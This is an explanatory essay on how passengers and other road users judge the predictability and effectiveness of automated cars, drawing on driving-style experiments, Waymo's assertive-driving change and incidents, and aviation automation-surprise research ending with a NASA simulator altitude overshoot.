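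Surprisal has several weaknesses as a measure of a passenger's experience. People seldom have exact probabilities in mind, so researchers have to ask for them or estimate them. The result depends on how finely the researchers divide the possible actions, since "the car brakes" is more probable than "the car brakes at 0.2 g". Surprisal also leaves out consequences, so an unexpected act of courtesy can score the same as an unexpected swerve towards a lorry.

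### What a software update changes

A software update can change how a car drives overnight, but the owner still expects it to drive as before. Tesla delivers its updates over the internet, and according to Dikmen they range from changing a display colour to enabling automated driving.

Suppose a car has braked early at all 200 red lights its owner has met in it, and an update then makes it brake late. A simple way to estimate an event's probability from experience is to add one to the number of times it has happened and divide by the number of occasions plus two. By this rule, the owner gives late braking a probability of 1/202, so the first late stop has a surprisal of 7.7 bits. The same stop is less surprising to a newcomer with no experience of the car, who gives late braking a probability of 1/2, for a surprisal of 1 bit.

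If the owner kept counting the old red lights as equally good evidence, the car would have to brake late another 200 times before the owner thought late braking as likely as early braking. Nobody literally counts like this, and one fright may outweigh many uneventful stops. Still, the example shows why a sentence in the release notes can be so useful, because an owner who knows that the old record no longer applies can discard it at once.

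Owners may not read such a sentence. Dikmen found that Tesla drivers looked for information online and did not use the owner's manual, and that most checked several sources after an update. These drivers were enthusiasts, however. Someone who borrows the car, or whose partner installed the update, may not know that anything has changed.

### Braking for a red light

The timing of an action affects how long a passenger waits for evidence of what the car will do. In the test-track situation with the red light, a car that brakes at a constant deceleration a from a speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 80 km/h, v is 22.2 metres per second. The table applies this formula to the braking ranges of the two driving styles.

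| Style and braking | Starts to slow before the line | Time from there to standstill | Speed 150 m before the line | Speed 100 m before the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive, 0.10 g | 252 m | 22.7 s | 62 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Defensive, 0.13 g | 194 m | 17.4 s | 70 km/h | 57 km/h |
| Aggressive, 0.17 g | 148 m | 13.3 s | 80 km/h | 66 km/h |
| Aggressive, 0.32 g | 79 m | 7.1 s | 80 km/h | 80 km/h |

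Before the car begins to slow, a passenger cannot tell from its motion whether it will stop or has failed to detect the light. This uncertainty ends 252 metres before the line if the car brakes at 0.10 g, but lasts another 7.8 seconds, until the car is 79 metres away, if it brakes at 0.32 g. The difference between the firmest defensive braking and the gentlest aggressive braking is only 46 metres, or about two seconds, so what participants experienced depended a good deal on how firmly the driver braked within each style's range.

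Passengers can draw different conclusions when a car has not yet braked, depending on how they expect it to brake. Suppose a passenger is 99 per cent sure that the car will stop at a light, and thinks it equally likely to have a gentle or a firm style. If the car has still not braked at 190 metres, the passenger can rule out the gentle style, and their estimate of the chance that the car has missed the light rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. A passenger who believes that the car always brakes gently will conclude at the same spot that something has gone wrong.

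The delay leaves a supervisor less time to intervene. An emergency stop from 80 km/h takes about 31 metres at 0.8 g, which is roughly what a car can manage on a dry road. If the supervisor knows that the car never starts braking later than 194 metres before the line, they can start to suspect a fault at that point and have 7.3 seconds left before an emergency stop becomes unavoidable. If normal braking can start as late as 79 metres before the line, the supervisor can't be sure of a fault until only 2.1 seconds remain, and they still need part of that time to react.

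People cannot always tell from early braking why a car is slowing or whether it will stop. On the test track, another car joined the road ahead as the participants approached the light, so gentle slowing could have been a response to either the car or the light. The defensive car also kept rolling where it could, so the start of braking did not necessarily mean it would stop. The calculation also ignores that drivers usually ease the brakes on and off, which lengthens the distances, and that a passenger looking at a phone may not notice braking at 0.10 g until the car has lost a good deal of speed.

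### Predictable and legible motion

In ordinary speech, people also call a car "predictable" when its intentions are easy to read. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictability from legibility by whether the observer infers the path from the goal or the goal from the path. Motion is predictable if it matches the path expected by an observer who knows the robot's goal. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and correctly from the path.

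Their model assumes that people expect efficient action. Every path ξ has a cost C(ξ), which might reflect its length or its sharp turns, and the observer expects a low cost. The predictability score is

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

so the cheapest path to a known goal is the most predictable one. For legibility, let P(G | ξ up to t) be the probability that the observer gives to the true goal G after watching the path until time t. If the whole motion takes time T, then

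legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G | ξ up to t) (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

with both integrals running from 0 to T. The weight T − t is largest at the start, so a correct guess counts for more the earlier the observer can make it. The probabilities come from the same assumption of efficiency. At each moment the observer compares the cost of the path so far, plus the cheapest way to finish it, with the cheapest path from the start. The larger this detour would be for a given goal, the less probable the observer considers that goal.

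Predictability and legibility can conflict when a car is about to turn right into a side street. The lowest-cost path stays in the middle of the lane until shortly before the corner, and until then it looks just like the path of a car going straight on. Suppose a cyclist behind estimates the probability of a turn at four equally spaced moments, as 50, 50, 60 and 90 per cent. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the legibility score is 0.56. If the car moves towards the kerb early, the estimates might be 50, 80, 90 and 99 per cent, and the score rises to 0.72. But moving early also raises the cost of the path, and if the cost goes from 1 to 2, the predictability score drops from 0.37 to 0.14. These numbers are invented, but experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed their prediction that predictability and legibility can contradict each other.

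The passenger in that car entered the address and knows the turn is coming. The drift towards the kerb gives the cyclist useful information, but to the passenger it has no purpose and may look like poor lane-keeping. An indicator light reduces this conflict because it signals the turn without changing the car's path, provided that people see it and the car uses it in time.

Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) computed the most legible paths that did not stray too far from what an observer would expect. In studies with novice users, legibility increased as long as the path stayed within this limit. Beyond it, the motion became confusing, and people grew less confident that they knew the robot's intent. A car that swings left to prepare for a right turn, as long lorries do, could cause similar confusion, since a cyclist might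 think it is turning left. These studies were about robots working near people, and none involved traffic. In a later article that combines the two papers, Dragan and Srinivasa still list generating such motion on the spot in complex situations as a remaining challenge.

AstaZero participants valued the defensive car's clearer intentions, which were partly due to its legibility in this sense. They called the car more predictable in the everyday sense of the word, which covers both qualities.

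### People inside and outside the car

A supervisor who has just approved a lane change knows the car's immediate goal but still needs to predict when the car will begin and whether it will abandon the attempt. A passenger can manage with rougher predictions. To hold a cup steady, for example, it is usually enough to know that the car will slow down soon, and a second more or less makes little difference.

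A car's action can be predictable to its passenger but not to people outside, who don't know where the car is going or how it usually drives. If a robotaxi passenger uses an app to ask to get out, the passenger expects the car to slow on an open road and pull towards the kerb, but a cyclist behind sees it brake for no visible reason. People outside can also expect an action that the passenger doesn't, as when a pedestrian steps up to a zebra crossing and expects the approaching car to stop while its passenger is reading.

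Scarì and colleagues studied how other drivers experience an automated car. They put 20 people in pairs in a virtual-reality simulator, where one car joined a motorway and another was already on it. Participants believed they were always driving against each other, but in half of the trials the other car was automated. Its controller used a model of human drivers to predict their responses to its manoeuvres. The cars had different colours so that participants could describe them separately afterwards.

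Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. One said that a green car, which was automated and predicted what human drivers would do, "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another complained of abrupt speed changes and unpredictable driving. Participants looked longer at the automated car than at the human-driven one, and felt safe less often at the end of the merge. In response, some sped up to get ahead of it, while others kept their distance.

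The experiment tested only one controller, which the team had adjusted to suit its simulator, and most participants were students or researchers at a technical university, so it does not establish how people perceive other automated cars in traffic. Participants might also have looked longer partly because they were curious about an odd driver, although their comments suggest that they were trying to work out what the car would do.

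Even a correct prediction may not be enough for a pedestrian to cross. Li, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *TailCue*, point out that pedestrians may understand an automated car's intention and still hesitate, because they usually wait for the vehicle to confirm it. This is reasonable, since a pedestrian who is 95 per cent sure that a car will stop still has good reason not to step out.

### How researchers measure predictability

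The AstaZero questionnaire asks about predictability in a single statement, which is easy to answer. But Angelopoulos and colleagues argue that one item cannot capture every aspect of a complex quality and gives inconsistent data.

Longer questionnaires can have the opposite problem of combining different things. Moritz Körber's 19-item trust questionnaire, listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), has a single subscale for understandability and predictability. It contains "The system reacts unpredictably" and a statement that it is difficult to identify what the system will do next, but also "The system state was always clear to me" and "I was able to understand why things happened".

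On a scale from 1 to 5, with the negative statements reversed so that a higher number is always favourable, two people can answer very differently and both average 3.5. A commuter who can foresee everything the car does but has no idea why might score 5 on both statements about prediction, 3 on the clarity of the system's state and 1 on understanding. A passenger who is often surprised but can always see the reason afterwards might score 2 on both statements about prediction and 5 on the other two. A designer who saw only the averages could not tell that the commuter needs explanations and the passenger needs earlier warning.

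Reviewers at the HRI Scale Database judged that the final items do not capture Körber's definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of an automated system. The questionnaire met 8 of their 13 criteria for developing a scale, including those for reporting reliability and testing validity.

Other researchers have tried to measure these qualities separately. Schrills and colleagues use two items each for transparency, understandability and predictability, so a researcher can average each pair on its own. Angelopoulos and colleagues reduced 64 statements about robots to 26, which fell into three groups: predictability, explainability and what they call illegibility. The illegibility statements, such as "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me", measure a general lack of understanding, whereas Dragan's legibility is about inferring a goal from motion.

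People may not judge two qualities separately even when a study scores them separately. In the first experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues, 322 people each looked at one of eight illustrated scenarios in which a robot headed for its charging station. The scenarios varied in how explainable, legible and predictable the robot's behaviour was. Changing the robot's explainability affected its predictability score more than changing its predictability did, with partial eta squared values of 0.12 and 0.07. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain.

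People who receive a good explanation may simply feel that they could have predicted the action, a possibility the paper itself raises. The explanations might also have helped people predict the robot better, or the team may have varied explainability more than predictability. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because participants rated the robot but did not have to predict its behaviour.

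Researchers can test people's predictions directly. Scarì and colleagues describe a procedure from robotics in which participants say what the machine will do next and how confident they are, then rate how well its behaviour matched their expectation. If participants give their confidence as a probability, researchers can score them by their average surprisal, where lower is better. On questions with two possible answers, someone who always says 50 per cent averages one bit. Someone who says 90 per cent and is right nine times out of ten averages 0.47 bits, while someone who says 99 per cent with the same record averages 0.68. Knowing the car lowers the score and overconfidence raises it, so the score gives information that a statement such as "the car felt predictable" does not. As with thinking aloud, though, the question may make participants more attentive than on an ordinary trip.

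## What makes a car seem effective, and why predictability need not follow

The researchers report that the aggressive car sometimes seemed more effective, but the AstaZero questionnaire had no item on effectiveness, so the word covers whatever participants had in mind. People who call a car effective may mean that it makes good progress, acts decisively, drives skilfully or finishes the trip without help, and one car can do well on some of these and badly on others.

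### What people mean by an effective car

Progress is the easiest to measure. The table shows how long the two AstaZero styles take to reach 80 km/h from a standstill at constant acceleration. The last column gives the time lost compared with covering the same distance at a steady 80 km/h.

| Style and acceleration | Time to reach 80 km/h | Distance covered | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive, 0.06 g | 37.8 s | 420 m | 18.9 s |
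| Defensive, 0.09 g | 25.2 s | 280 m | 12.6 s |
| Aggressive, 0.11 g | 20.6 s | 229 m | 10.3 s |
| Aggressive, 0.23 g | 9.8 s | 109 m | 4.9 s |

The gentlest start adds 14 seconds more to a trip than the strongest, or almost a minute and a half over six such starts. But the strongest defensive start adds only 2.3 seconds more than the gentlest aggressive one. Few people would notice arriving a minute later after a half-hour drive, but they can feel weak acceleration every time the car sets off. A gentle car may therefore seem slower than it is.

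Decisiveness is how readily a car commits to an action once traffic allows it. A car that creeps forward and stops three times at a junction may lose only five seconds, but its passengers will probably doubt that it can cope. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), one reader describes robotaxis that freeze or overreact to minor obstacles and cause traffic jams. Such stories show what annoys people but not how often it happens.

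Skill is control over the car, and people can recognise it at any speed. A car that takes a bend slowly in one smooth curve looks more skilful than one that takes it quickly with several steering corrections.

Finishing the trip without help matters most in a robotaxi, where nobody can take the wheel. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that California had already banned the company's cars from its freeways that month, and that Waymo then suspended interstate driving nationwide. The fleet now runs mainly on local roads and minor state highways, so a passenger crossing a large city may still arrive without help, but more slowly.

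Engineers who adapt a car to its passengers have to turn such qualities into numbers. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* describes three invented passengers for testing a controller. One of them, Alice, scores each moment of a ride by the car's speed alone. Another, Bob, uses this formula from the 2026 paper:

score = speed − 2 × |forward acceleration| − 3 × |sideways acceleration| − 4 × motion sickness

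The vertical bars mean that braking counts against the car as much as speeding up. The third passenger, Zoey, reacts sharply once motion sickness passes a threshold. None of the three scores has a term for predictability. If a hard stop makes Bob no sicker, it gets the same score whether or not he saw it coming. The profiles are only test cases, but tuning a controller to them would not directly reward it for giving passengers notice of what the car is about to do.

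### What passengers read into a car's motion

Passengers infer a car's qualities from how it moves. Johansson, Ekman and colleagues (2021) studied these inferences in *Capable and considerate*, using what the 18 AstaZero participants said during and after their rides. They excluded two other people, one because of a technical fault and the other because that person suspected a human was driving.

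The team first counted remarks about physical properties of the driving, such as acceleration. They then collected remarks in which participants attributed something to the car beyond these properties. They wrote each idea on a note and grouped similar notes until the groups were stable.

Participants talked most about how strongly the car accelerated, how smoothly it changed speed, where it placed itself in the lane and how far it kept from other objects. They called the acceleration slow almost only in the defensive car and powerful almost only in the aggressive one, but they criticised lane position in both. They saw strong acceleration as part of a style and poor lane position as a mistake, so a car can seem unskilled whether it drives defensively or aggressively.

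Johansson and colleagues sorted the further inferences into four groups:

- Functionality is what participants thought the car must be able to do in order to drive, such as see, evaluate or calculate. One had the feeling that the car "had seen the pedestrian".
- Ability is how well the car carries out particular actions. It includes keeping control, handling a situation and signalling an action in advance.
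- Awareness is what the car seems to know about itself, its surroundings, upcoming events and traffic rules, including unwritten ones.
- Character is an impression of the car as a whole, for instance as competent, professional or respectful.

Participants often drew one inference from another. One who felt a jerky movement at the roundabout concluded that the car had detected the roundabout too late and so lacked foresight. Johansson and colleagues point out that people may also reason in the opposite direction, from a belief that a car is intelligent to an assumption that it can sense whatever it needs to. Either way, a passenger can form a detailed and possibly wrong mental model of the car from a few minutes of its motion.

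The team found two themes, capability and consideration, across ability, awareness and character. Capability is how well the car performs the driving task, which is close to what people mean by effectiveness. Consideration is how well it treats its passengers and other road users, which the team says includes signalling its intentions to the passenger. On this account, a passenger can think a car drives well and still feel that it should have given more notice.

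The two themes do not match the two styles neatly. One participant disliked the aggressive car's habit of cutting corners and called it unprofessional, "even if it is 100 percent safe". Another found the defensive car "almost too kind". Quick progress can also be considerate. A third participant did not mind the aggressive car's hard acceleration, because a self-driving car that set off very slowly would irritate the drivers behind it.

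Firm braking could also be clearer than gentle braking. At the pedestrian crossing, one participant took a distinct deceleration as evidence that the car had detected something. When the car braked more smoothly in the other run, the same participant felt no signal that it had detected the person crossing.

Overall, slow acceleration, smooth changes of speed and long distances led to more favourable inferences. However, the counts are in single figures, and the researchers chose how to group the remarks. The analysis is therefore better evidence of what passengers can infer than of how many do.

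### Whether people prefer a car that drives as they do

Drivers expect an automated car to drive as they do, so a car that copied its owner's driving might seem both predictable and effective. Three experiments tested parts of this idea, with mixed results.

In *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles* (2021), Ma and Zhang used a questionnaire to select 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers. Each rode in either an aggressive or a defensive car in a driving simulator, which made four groups of eight. The aggressive car averaged 52 mph in a 45 mph zone and braked about twice as hard before junctions as the defensive car, which kept to the limit. Participants faced eight ordinary situations and four hazards, and could take control at any time by pressing a button.

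| Driver and car | Comfort (0 to 8) | Felt safety (0 to 8) | Takeovers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive driver, aggressive car | 6.50 | 5.88 | 2.00 |
| Aggressive driver, defensive car | 5.75 | 5.88 | 2.75 |
| Defensive driver, aggressive car | 4.00 | 3.88 | 3.00 |
| Defensive driver, defensive car | 6.63 | 7.00 | 1.00 |

Defensive drivers felt significantly safer and more comfortable in the defensive car and took over less often. Aggressive drivers were more tolerant, and the small differences between their two groups were not significant. People were more satisfied when the car's style matched their own. Usefulness is the closest of these ratings to effectiveness, and all four groups rated the car as useful on average, even when the styles did not match, though some groups may have rated it more useful than others.

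The takeovers show two different complaints about the car. Three aggressive drivers took control 16 times on straight roads because they wanted more progress, and in 13 of those cases they then drove faster than the car had. In the aggressive car, defensive drivers who took over before a junction did so about 155 metres from the stop line on average, compared with 102 metres for aggressive drivers. The defensive drivers had probably expected the car to brake sooner. The participants had a mean age of 23, and because the simulator did not move, they could not feel the acceleration they were judging.

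*Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023) reports a German motorway experiment with 42 Mercedes-Benz employees. The researchers measured how participants drove on a 71 km route and, for the second half, asked them to show how they would like an automated car to drive. Participants then rode the route in a car presented as a Level 3 vehicle. It was actually a Level 2 car supervised by a safety driver, and it drove very defensively.

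The car's style was close to their own for 23 people, who rated comfort at 2.26 on a scale from −3 to 3, and more defensive than their own for the other 19, who rated it at 1.83. Similarity made no difference to how safe they felt. When participants demonstrated the style they wanted, they drove much as they normally did, but 26 of the 42 later chose the defensive car's style as one they would like. People may not know which style they want until they have experienced it as passengers. Nobody rode in a car that drove more aggressively than they did, so the experiment did not test whether they would have minded that.

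Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) asked about predictability directly in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*. They put 32 people in a high-fidelity simulator on a rural road with bends and oncoming lorries, in dry weather and in rain. Each person experienced four driving styles: a passive one that moved well away from oncoming traffic, one that kept strictly to the centre of the lane, a sporty one, and a replay of the participant's own driving. Higher numbers in the table are more favourable, and trust has a shorter scale than the other two ratings.

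| Style | Predictability | Ride comfort | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.44 | 8.40 | 3.95 |
| Lane centre | 7.87 | 7.92 | 3.89 |
| Own driving replayed | 7.63 | 7.06 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 6.64 | 5.80 | 3.04 |

People found the passive car significantly more predictable than one that replayed their own driving. When they had to identify the styles, they recognised the replay only 48 per cent of the time, so many of them did not know their own driving well enough to predict the car from it. Drivers also know what is about to happen from their own steering, and they lose that information as passengers. A car that imitates its owner's driving may therefore still surprise them.

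### Robotaxis that drive more assertively

Waymo has tried a similar change of style on public roads. In June 2025, SFist (2025) reported that the company's cars had begun to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. The company wanted passengers to reach their destinations sooner. Chris Ludwick, a Waymo director of product management, later described the aim as cars that are "confidently assertive" in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), and added that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

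Jennifer Jeffries, a passenger Bindley interviewed, had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024. She used to avoid them for trips downtown, and once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. Now she takes them downtown and thinks they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, maybe better. But they also pass closer to other cars than a human would, and she sometimes thinks, "that was really close". So she finds the same cars both more effective and more startling. This is only one account, though, and a close pass can alarm even a passenger who expected it.

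The change also affected people outside the cars. A pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, had just walked past the front of a waiting Waymo when it started to accelerate. He said he was "taken off guard" and guessed, correctly, that the company had made its cars more aggressive.

Another Waymo product director, David Margines, argued the opposite in a *San Francisco Chronicle* remark quoted by SFist, saying that an assertive driver is "more predictable" because it does what people expect of other humans. Both men can be right because they had different expectations in mind. A driver who expects a robotaxi to behave like other traffic will be less surprised if it takes its turn promptly at a four-way stop. Schreiber expected the strict caution for which Waymos were known, so the more human behaviour surprised him.

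Waymo's crash record does not show whether the new style is an improvement. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles to the end of June 2026. These figures combine miles from before and after the change, and they do not measure whether passengers could predict the car's actions.

Users of Chinese robotaxis describe the reverse combination, cars that are fairly predictable but less effective than they want. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) draws on 22 first-person rides and interviews with 18 people who had taken between one and more than 100 rides. Users valued the cars' consistent behaviour from one trip to the next, but over-cautious driving and fixed pick-up and drop-off points were among their most noticeable frustrations. Some users felt safer because of the caution. All 18 were between 19 and 29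 years old, and people who disliked their first ride had less reason to become regular users.

### How the two judgements can separate

These cases fit a general argument:

1. People judge effectiveness mainly by results.
2. They judge predictability by what they can tell before each action.
3. A car that adapts to what its sensors detect varies its actions, partly for reasons its user cannot see.
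4. A car can therefore achieve good results while its user has little idea what it will do next.

The first premise is only partly true. Passengers judge progress by how long a trip takes, and they know at the end whether the car needed help. But they judge decisiveness and skill during the action. The participant who felt a jerk at the roundabout, for example, inferred that the car lacked foresight. An abrupt action can make a car seem both less predictable and less effective.

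The second premise follows from the definition of predictability, while the third depends on the car and on where its user is looking. Deng and He report that leading robotaxis combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. These sensors may detect things a passenger cannot see. But adaptation surprises the user only when the car responds to something the user has not noticed, or responds in an unfamiliar way.

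One participant in the AstaZero experiment judged both the effectiveness and the predictability of a single action. When the aggressive car passed the cyclist, the participant thought it had "probably reacted in a correct way" but "could have informed me a bit earlier". The project's abstract places effectiveness and unpredictability in different situations, so this remark, quoted by Johansson and colleagues, is a closer example of an action that seems effective but not predictable. The example is imperfect because "correct" is weaker than "effective" and the participant said "probably". It also cannot support the third premise, since a human was driving and no sensors were involved.

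Hard braking may prevent a collision and still hurt a passenger who has not braced for it. In *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, Richman (2026) reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres in Waymo and Zoox robotaxis injured test drivers, some of whom needed months off work.

Adapting to traffic does not guarantee a good result either. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo reached a line of traffic that police were holding back on a California freeway while others cleared debris. It edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers closed the gap, and the car returned to its lane, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The car had responded to a real opening but misjudged what it meant, and its behaviour was both hard to predict and ineffective.

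### Ten roundabout entries

An invented example shows how much predictability and effectiveness can differ. Suppose a passenger rides through ten roundabouts and cannot see the traffic that the car's sensors detect. Before each entry, the passenger assigns a probability of 0.70 that the car will wait, 0.25 that it will go straight in and 0.05 that it will change lane first. These actions have surprisals of 0.51, 2.00 and 4.32 bits. Each wait adds six seconds to the trip, and the other two actions add no time.

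One car always waits. Its average surprisal is 0.51 bits, and it loses 60 seconds over the ten entries. The other car adapts to the traffic. It waits four times, goes five times and changes lane once, so it loses only 24 seconds. Its average surprisal is

(4 × 0.51 + 5 × 2.00 + 1 × 4.32) ÷ 10 = 1.64 bits

The adaptive car saves 36 seconds but is more than three times as surprising by this measure.

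Now suppose the passenger can see whether there is a gap in the traffic. There is a gap on the five occasions when the adaptive car goes straight in, and none on the other five. When the passenger sees a gap, they give a probability of 0.90 to going, 0.08 to waiting and 0.02 to changing lane. When they see none, they give 0.90 to waiting, 0.08 to changing lane and 0.02 to going. Nine of the adaptive car's ten actions now match what the passenger thought most likely, with a surprisal of 0.15 bits each. Only the lane change is still unexpected, at 3.64 bits.

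| | Car that always waits | Car that adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Time lost | 60 s | 24 s |
| Average surprisal if the passenger cannot see the gap | 0.51 bits | 1.64 bits |
| Average surprisal if the passenger can see the gap | 1.90 bits | 0.50 bits |

The order has reversed, even though both cars drive as before. A passenger who can see an open road does not expect the cautious car to sit still, so its five needless waits surprise the passenger and slow the trip. For this passenger, the more effective car is also the more predictable one. Two passengers could therefore disagree about which car is more predictable because one sits in the front and the other in the back.

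The result depends on the invented probabilities, and a passenger who thought waiting and going equally likely would find less difference between the cars. The example also assumes that the adaptive car chooses well. If it sometimes entered a gap that was too small, the time it saved would not make it effective.

### The effect of a general impression

A sceptic might reply that people do not judge effectiveness and predictability separately, because someone who likes a car may rate it highly on everything. The ratings that Haselberger and colleagues collected fit this objection, since the four styles ranked in the same order on predictability, comfort and trust. In the experiment with illustrated robots, better explanations raised predictability scores, which also suggests that one good quality can improve the rating of another.

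The ratings could fall in the same order without a general impression causing it. The passive car may have been both easier to predict and more comfortable, perhaps because people are more comfortable when they can foresee a bend or a swerve. The ratings also cover whole rides, so they could hide moments when a car was predictable but uncomfortable, or the reverse.

Some of the data count against the idea that people's ratings all come from a single general impression of the car. In the same experiment, people with a more anxious driving style tended to trust the system less and think it less reliable, but to rate it as more predictable. They seem to have felt able to foresee what the car would do without liking it. The correlations were small, and the team tested many of them, so this evidence is only suggestive.

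The motorway experiment gives some support to each side. The people who chose the car's style as one they would like rated its overall strategy at 4.54 out of 5, compared with 3.94 among the others. They also found it easier to comprehend, at 4.31 compared with 4.00. Both ratings were higher in the same group, as we would expect if the objection were right. But Vasile and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how likeable or intelligent the car seemed, although both averages were slightly higher among those who chose its style.

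Participants in these experiments never rated effectiveness and predictability separately after each action, so a general impression remains a plausible reason why the two often go together. But it does not explain remarks like the one about the cyclist, in which a passenger approved of an action but criticised the lack of notice.

### What experience can teach

Another reply, that the separation is temporary because users learn how a car behaves, is partly true, but the effect depends on what they learn. Suppose the roundabout passenger rides in the adaptive car until they know that it waits at 40 per cent of entries, goes at 50 per cent and changes lane at 10 per cent. If they still cannot see the gap, their average surprisal falls only from 1.64 to 1.36 bits. With the car that always waits, the same amount of experience brings average surprisal almost to zero.

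To predict the adaptive car better, a passenger has to learn what its choices depend on and be able to see it. A passenger who knows that the car goes whenever a gap reaches a certain length, and who can judge that length, could predict nearly every entry. One who reads in the back seat may not learn the rule even after a hundred trips.

Studies of actual rides offer more evidence about trust than about prediction. On the German motorway, average trust rose from 3.47 to 3.64 on a five-point scale after one automated ride. Deng and He likewise found that riding in robotaxis affected people's trust in them. People may come to trust a car because nothing bad has happened, even if they are no better at predicting what it will do.

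Software updates can also make a user's past experience misleading, as with the car that began to brake late at red lights. Schreiber noticed the change in Waymo's driving after one surprise, but he could clearly see what the car did and already knew its reputation.

Experience helps least in unusual situations. As Waymo has expanded to more cities, its cars have kept meeting situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A daily passenger may know how the car handles every roundabout on the way to work but not what it will do when a police officer waves it through a red light.

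## Automation surprise

Airline pilots had a similar mix of approval and unease in the 1980s, as computers took over more of their work. Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, spent three years studying crews of the Boeing 757, then an advanced aircraft, at two US airlines. Wiener (1989) reported in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* that the pilots were generally enthusiastic but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. According to Wiener's *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, the equipment worked "as advertised" and was highly reliable, yet the crews had reservations about safety.

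About ten years later, *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, by Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, compared Wiener's results with a survey of Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at another airline and found that these attitudes had remained remarkably stable. Pilots felt more comfortable with automation as they gained experience with it.

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its user did not expect, or fails to do what the user expected. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings wrote a handbook chapter called "Automation Surprises" in 1997, and the term has since spread from aviation to other fields, including driving.

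### Why pilots ask what the automation is doing

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on conversations with pilots, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. Pilots described automation that was "strong but sometimes silent" and hard to direct when time was short. These pilots asked what it was doing, what it would do next, how they had got into the current mode and how to stop it.

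Each of the three properties removes something pilots use to predict the aircraft. Strong automation can change its behaviour without a new instruction, so pilots cannot tell what it is doing just by remembering the last button they pressed. If it gives little feedback, they may not notice the change. In the cockpits that Woods and Sarter studied, the main sign was often a few abbreviations on a display, and pilots had to know when to look for them and then work out what they meant for the flight. If the automation is also hard to redirect, a pilot who does notice the change may not be able to correct it quickly, because programming takes attention and pilots have the least to spare when something has already gone wrong.

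When ice builds up on the wings, the autopilot may compensate for the uneven lift without alerting the crew, who see an aircraft flying normally. When the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, the pilots have to take over an aircraft that is suddenly difficult to fly. Woods and Sarter point out that a human colleague at the controls would have mentioned that the aircraft was taking more effort to control.

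They conclude that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without having just been given an instruction, users have gaps in their mental models, and the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's movement instead of its displays, for example when it flies past the point where it should have begun to descend. That may leave too little time to recover. Most surprises end harmlessly, but some contribute to accidents. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after their crews could not overcome the effects of an automatic system called MCAS, according to Barshi, Degani and colleagues in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*.

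### A climb that did not stop at 5,000 feet

One well-documented surprise happened in a NASA simulator study, in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions. Everett Palmer, a NASA researcher, reported the case in 1995, and Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, retell it:

1. The aircraft was level at 2,100 feet, and the crew received clearance to climb to 5,000 feet.
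2. The captain entered 5,000 feet, which armed the "altitude capture", the function that stops a climb at the chosen height. The captain also set a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute.
3. Passing 4,000 feet, the captain pressed a button that made the autopilot hold a set airspeed instead of a set rate of climb. The capture stayed armed.
4. Three seconds later, the autopilot began its procedure for levelling off smoothly. It did this by itself because the aircraft was getting close to 5,000 feet. The capture no longer counted as armed, since it was now under way.
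5. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned a wheel to raise the rate of climb to about 4,000 feet per minute. This cancelled the levelling-off, and nothing remained to stop the climb.
6. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet, still climbing at about 4,000 feet per minute. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and told the autopilot to hold the current height. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly.

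The captain's explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed and the captain then unknowingly cancelled it. A display showed the autopilot's change of state in step 4, when one abbreviation disappeared from a small window and another appeared beside it. But the captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second later, too soon for anyone to have read the display and reacted.

Rushby and colleagues compare the real system with a mental model a pilot might plausibly have. In this model, the capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot deliberately disarms it, and changing the way the aircraft climbs does not affect it. The model is correct for most of the climb, and the capture did stay armed when the captain made such a change in step 3. But a similar change near the target height cancelled the capture.

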